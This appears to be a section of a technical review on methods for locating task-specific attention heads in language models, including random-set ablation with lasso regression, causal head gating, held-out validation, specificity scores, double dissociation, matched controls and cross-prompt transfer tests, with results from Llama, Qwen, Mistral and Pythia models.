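The most direct search is greedy. The researcher removes each head one at a time, restoring it before testing the next, then leaves out the head whose removal did the most damage and repeats the process. Finding five heads among 1,024 takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. If each evaluation uses 100 math problems, the model writes about half a million solutions.

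Bair and colleagues remove random sets of heads and work out each head's effect from the results. Suppose a model scores 80% when intact, 50% without heads A and B, 50% without A and C, and 80% without B and C. Head A must account for the drop, even though no run removed it alone.

With many heads, this becomes a regression. Let y_i be the accuracy in run i, and let Φ_ij be 1 if that run removed head j and 0 if it didn't. The model is

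y_i ≈ b + Φ_i1 x_1 + Φ_i2 x_2 + … + Φ_iN x_N

where b is the baseline accuracy and x_j is the effect of removing head j. A hundred runs give 100 equations for more than 1,000 unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Lasso regression chooses among them by minimising

(1/2M) × sum of squared errors over the M runs + λ × (|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_N|)

The second term penalises every nonzero effect, so most effects in the solution are exactly zero. The candidates are the five heads with the most negative effects. Compressed sensing means recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements.

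The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Backup heads, which compensate when another head is removed, break the second assumption. The search for math heads in Llama-3.1-8B used only 100 runs, each removing about 2% of the heads (20 of 1,024). Any particular pair of heads had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being removed together in a given run. If two heads could each make up for the loss of the other, the search would almost certainly miss both.

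Removing 2% of the heads per run is a compromise. Removing more would test each head more often but damage the model so much that individual effects disappear. At 2%, each head was missing in about two of the 100 runs. Bair and colleagues balanced the sets so that every head was missing about equally often, since purely random sets would test some heads repeatedly and others never.

They compared the searches on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the five heads that each one selected. The general score is the average of HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and changes are in percentage points:

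| Search | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Each head once | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random sets | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Balanced random sets | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The 48.4-point drop on GSM8K comes from a fairly lucky search. Over three searches with different random seeds, balanced sets lowered GSM8K by an average of 40.6 points. The saving in evaluations is also smaller than the table suggests, because the count of 100 leaves out those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three removal rates. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The method saves more evaluations on larger models, or when a researcher can reuse settings that already work.

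A single search can also miss important heads. On average, 100 balanced runs recovered half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, as ranked by testing each head separately. With 300 runs, these shares rose to two thirds and just over half.

Quirke (2026) had similar trouble in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* when he used random sets to check heads he had already found by removing them one at a time. The sets recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in a Qwen model and the top head for questions about digits in a Llama model, but not all of the five-head groups.

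### Five heads in six models

Bair and colleagues applied the search to instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These are the changes in percentage points after removing the five heads selected for mathematics or for code. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems:

| Model | GSM8K, without math heads | General score, without math heads | MBPP, without code heads | General score, without code heads |
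|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |

Testing only on the general benchmarks would have made all of these heads look almost dispensable. In the worst case, removing five heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score by 60 points on GSM8K and by one point on the general benchmarks.

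The four general benchmarks are multiple choice, while GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write out its answers, so the drops could reflect damage to its general ability to write. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads selected on GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of short calculations that needs no written solution. The evidence for code is weaker because the second programming test, HumanEval, also requires writing.

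Two of the math heads in Llama-3.1-8B, L16H21 and L15H13, together account for a 35-point drop on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied both heads by other methods and found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. It's reassuring that a search based only on accuracy found the same heads.

The drops in the general score are small partly because Bair and colleagues filtered their search results. Before measuring the effects, they excluded what they call universal heads, which several tasks need. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the universal head L1H29 lowered the mathematics score by 81 points, the code score by 63 and the general score by 38. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on MBPP it always returned a function that tests for prime numbers. Excluding such heads is reasonable in a search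 for specific ones, but the table therefore doesn't show how specific the unfiltered results would be.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that capabilities are more localised in larger models. Their figures don't support this well, since the drop on GSM8K was smaller in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in either of the smaller ones.

They call the heads "necessary, but not sufficient". In preliminary experiments, keeping the selected heads and removing most of the others gave poor results, so the heads don't solve math problems by themselves. This finding is easy to misread. Quirke, for example, cites the same work as evidence that one to five heads "can suffice" for some capabilities.

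### Learning a gate for each head

Causal head gating, introduced by Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjusts all the heads at once instead of removing sets of them. It multiplies each head's output by a gate g between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact). The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent finds the gates that minimise

−ln p(target text | prompt, gates) − λ × sum over heads of ln(g / (1 − g))

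The first term is the usual loss on text that requires the capability. The second is a weak push on every gate, with a cap on its size. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once without any push, then twice more from that starting point, once in each direction. The two results classify each head:

| Type of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
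|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering (harms the task) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

If the researcher fitted the gates just once, a gate that stayed open only because nothing pushed it closed would look important. Fitting them once with a push toward open and once with a push toward closed identifies such gates. The method needs only example text, which can include long written solutions, and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

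On mathematics, Nam and colleagues classified 52.6% of the heads in four Llama models as facilitating, while Bair and colleagues removed only five heads, but the two methods use different criteria. A gate can stay open because its head slightly improves the prediction of any part of a written solution, including the English and the formatting, whereas the random-set search selects for the largest drops in accuracy. Fitting gates on a math dataset alone therefore doesn't identify heads specific to mathematics.

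Gating handles backup heads better than random sets do. If either of two heads can do a job, pushing the gates towards 0 closes one and leaves the other open, and which one closes may depend on the random seed. A head that is facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others may therefore have a substitute, so a single run is weak evidence that a head is dispensable. Nam and colleagues fitted each case with ten seeds and found that 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. At most 1.5% of the heads in any model were facilitating in every run for questions about syntax, compared with between 18% and 38% for mathematics.

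### Confirming the result on new questions

A search makes many comparisons and keeps the most extreme, so some of the measured damage will be luck. Consider a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. With 100 questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

Suppose a researcher removes each of 1,024 heads in turn, none of the removals does any harm, and the measurement errors are independent. The lowest of the 1,024 scores would on average be about 3.2 standard errors below 80%, so removing that head would appear to lower the score by about 13 percentage points.

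Scoring every head on the same questions reduces this error. If removing a harmless head turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right on average, the standard error of the difference over 100 questions is √(0.04 / 100) = 0.02. The worst of 1,024 harmless heads would still appear to lower accuracy by about 0.06, so a real effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance using the search data alone.

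New questions solve the problem because the chance variation that made the head look important in the search doesn't carry over to them. The researcher has already chosen the head, so there is only one comparison to make, and if the head doesn't matter, ablating it should cause no drop on average. Using more questions also makes the estimate more precise. At 80% accuracy, the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

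Bair and colleagues searched with 100 problems from GSM8K and reported results on the full dataset. Even if the full set included all the search problems, they would make up less than 8% of it, so luck in the search can't explain drops of 20 to 60 points. The swearing results need more caution because the final score used 12 prompts that asked the model for swear words, and 6 of them were also used in the search.

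Testing the selected heads on new questions of the same kind rules out a lucky sample, but a second dataset is needed to check that the heads don't matter only for the first dataset's format. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling heads selected on the short calculations in Arithmetic lowered the score on GSM8K's word problems by 37.2 points and the general score by only 0.16. The effect also carried over in the other direction, from word problems to short calculations.

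Any choice made by looking at scores is part of the search, including how many heads to remove, which regression settings to use, and whether to exclude a head because removing it also harmed performance on the controls. The researcher should make all of these choices before looking at the new data.

### Scoring specificity

A specificity score subtracts damage to the controls from damage to the target. Quirke uses the most damaged control:

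specificity = damage to the target − largest damage to any control

He measured damage as the fall in the log probability of the right answer, in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He wrote 25 prompts each for arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and simple facts, and searched for five heads for each kind of prompt in each model. These are three of the 18 results, in nats:

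| Model and target | Damage to target | Largest control damage | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 |
| Llama, digits | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 |

Removing the Mistral heads damaged another kind of prompt as much as it damaged arithmetic. Without controls, these heads would look more important for arithmetic than the Llama heads do for digits. Quirke judged 13 of the 18 groups cleanly selective. Two more had wider side effects, and three failed.

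Averaging the controls, as the TPP score for sparse autoencoders does, can hide this kind of failure. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.95 nats on the target, 0.95 on one control and nothing on four others, the average control damage is only 0.19 and specificity appears to be 0.76. Subtracting the largest control damage instead gives a specificity of zero. But the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, so this score underestimates specificity, especially with many controls.

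Scores on different tasks also need a common scale. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a 20-point drop from 80% removes 36% of the model's advantage over chance, while the same drop from 45% removes all of it. Dividing each drop by the intact model's advantage over chance makes the tasks more comparable, unless that advantage is tiny.

A high score can also disappear with more testing. Ablating the five arithmetic heads in the Qwen model at first did 0.364 nats of damage to arithmetic and at most 0.051 to any control. Quirke then tested them on 120 arithmetic prompts and more controls, counting exact answers. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 9.2 points, but the largest control drop was 10 points, mostly on clock-time questions. He concludes that the damage isn't specific to arithmetic. However, working out the time three hours after five o'clock requires addition, so this control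 may be too close to the target. The heads could still be specific to calculation more broadly.

### Double dissociation

Even a high specificity score may only mean that the target task is more fragile than the controls, a doubt that also applied to the J-space ablation. Better evidence comes from a double dissociation, in which removing component A damages task X but not task Y, and removing component B damages Y but not X. If X were just more fragile, removing B should have damaged it too. The idea comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries. Dong and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they removed subject-specific experts from DeepSeek-R1.

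Nam and colleagues looked for this pattern in two ways of telling a model what to do. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, such as ten pairs of singular and plural words. Instruction following means doing the same task from a written description. (Their version of the instruction prompt also included one example.) They fitted gates to the difference between two losses:

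loss on the format to keep − loss on the format to forget

They used a version of Llama-3.2-3B and six simple tasks, fitting the gates on five tasks at a time and testing on the sixth. These are the results in percent when the sixth task was turning singular words into plurals:

| Gates | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Keep examples, forget instructions | 92 | 0 |
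| Keep instructions, forget examples | 0 | 21 |

The second row shows a clean separation. In the third row, the model also lost most of its ability to follow instructions. Accuracy with examples held up well on four of the six tasks, and accuracy with instructions held up on three. Both held up only for English-to-French translation and putting verbs in the past tense, so the double dissociation is clean for two of the six tasks.

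The test on a sixth task is essential because the loss directly rewards gates that keep one format and ruin the other, so success on the five fitting tasks would show little more than that the fitting worked. The objective also rewards anything that makes the right answer unlikely, so zero accuracy doesn't prove that the model can no longer work out the task. Nam and colleagues conclude cautiously that the two abilities "may be separable" at the level of heads, depending on the task.

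### Matched controls

A matched control removes groups of heads that resemble the selected group, to estimate the general harm from removing such a group. Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B and found an average drop of 6 points on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of about 6. This drop is noticeable but far smaller than the 40.6-point drop from removing the selected heads.

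A control that matches only the number of heads may not be enough, because heads in some layers matter more than heads in others. All the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found were in the first two layers. Matching the number of heads in each layer removes this difference, but a test on Pythia-2.8B shows that it isn't always possible to build such a control.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the model's weights to estimate which heads could pass information to which others. He then divided the heads into groups with many strong connections and selected the group that held most of the best induction heads. To test it, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, but a model that can copy should predict the repeat well. The score is

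induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the repeat

In the intact model, the losses were 12.78 and 0.41 nats. Wang replaced the output of every head in the group with its average, which left the first loss at 12.68 but raised the second to 12.31. The model could no longer use the repetition. He then ran two kinds of control, each with five random sets, and took the median:

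| Heads removed from Pythia-2.8B | Share of induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| The selected group (443 heads) | 97.1% |
| 443 heads from outside the group, in any layer | 2.9% |
| 443 heads with the same number in each layer | 90.5% |

The control in the last row took 222 of its 443 heads from the group itself, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how much damage similar heads outside the group would do, and it can't be used to conclude that the group isn't special. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and in 17 layers the group included more than half of them, which left too few other heads for a control of the same size. If 20 of a layer's heads belong to the group, for example, only 12 are outside it, so a control with 20 heads in that layer has to take 8 from the group.

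Because the control sets are the same size as the group and don't overlap with it, the difference is unlikely to be a general effect of removing many heads. But only 581 heads lie outside the group, and each control set contains 443 of them. Any two of the five sets therefore share at least 305 heads, which makes them closer to one test than to five independent ones. The control sets also couldn't match the group's distribution over layers, so the position of the heads could explain part of the difference.

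A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of heads from inside and outside the group in each layer. In a layer with 20 group heads and 12 others, the researcher would remove 12 group heads in one run and the 12 others in another. Across the whole model, each run could remove up to 221 heads. Removing only part of the group might leave backup heads in place, so a small effect would be hard to interpret, but a large difference between the two runs would be good evidence.

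This result would be imprecise even with a perfect control, because the group contains 43% of the model's heads. The evidence is better in GPT-2 small, where the group had only 30 of 144 heads. Removing it destroyed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for controls matched by layer. But removing the group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7, so the group isn't specific to copying. Removing just the five best induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats.

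Some models may be too fragile for this kind of test. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing the group destroyed all of the gain, but removing size-matched controls also destroyed 63.5% of it. Wang reports this model as a caveat, not as support for his map.

The number of random sets also matters. If the selected group were another random set, it would still do more damage than all five controls one time in six. With 99 controls, that would happen one time in 100. Five controls may be enough when the difference is as large as 94.7% against 1.9%, but not when it is a few points.

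### Testing the claimed role

A head can pass all of these checks without doing what a researcher thinks it does. If removing a head damages subtraction, that head might signal that the operation is subtraction, carry information about the numbers, or help the model output the answer.

Quirke compared three common kinds of evidence for a head's role with a stricter test. The first is necessity, which means that removing the head hurts performance on the task. The second is decodability, which means that a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output. The third is same-prompt repair, in which the researcher removes the head, restores its original output at some of the tokens, and measures how much of the damage disappears. Repair at the prompt's tokens suggests that the model needs the head while processing the question, and repair at the answer's tokens suggests it needs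 the head while answering.

The stricter test is cross-prompt transfer. Suppose a head's output causes the model to add. Quirke would take that output from a prompt like "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" and insert it while the model processes "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" If the head does have this role, the model should now assign a higher probability to 7:00 than to 3:00.

A rise in the probability of 7:00 doesn't prove that the inserted output carries the operation, because it might also carry other information from the first prompt. The test therefore needs controls. In the same-computation control, both prompts ask for the same operation, so there is no new operation to transfer. In the same-answer control, the prompts ask for different operations but have the same answer. Inserting a prompt's own output back into it checks that the procedure itself doesn't disrupt the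 model.

The clock-time heads in the Qwen model were promising candidates, but the output of the leading head, L0H0, evidently carried something general about the prompt it came from, not the instruction to add. Removing the five heads did 1.875 nats of damage. Restoring L0H0's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of its share of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer's tokens. When Quirke moved this output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in the same-computation control. Impossible answers also became more likely.

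Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the three usual checks, with repair at the prompt's tokens, but failed to transfer cleanly. Some had almost no effect on the new prompt or pushed the answer the wrong way. Others had an effect similar to that of the controls. He ran the complete transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so the list isn't a full survey.

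The failures could also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough, so he tried it where he expected it to work. Adding a direction known to represent a task raised a Qwen model's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear. When the prompt clearly asked for the opposite task, adding it never changed the answer. In one of three tiny models trained to add and subtract, the method overrode the prompt, raising the share of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for a random direction of the same size. The other two models didn't form a strong enough signal to test. These checks all used directions in the residual stream, so they don't show that moving one head's output could override a clear instruction in a large model, even if the head carried an operation.

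The results therefore affect some claims about L0H0 more than others:

| Claim | Status after the transfer test |
|---|---|
| The model needs this head for these clock-time questions | Survives |
| Its output contains information about the task | Survives |
| It does its main work while the model processes the question | Survives |
| Its output tells the model to add, whatever the prompt | No support |
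| No part of the model carries such an instruction | Not established |

The claims that still hold are enough to decide whether to delete the head. Calling it an "addition head", or changing it to control what the model calculates, also requires the transfer test.
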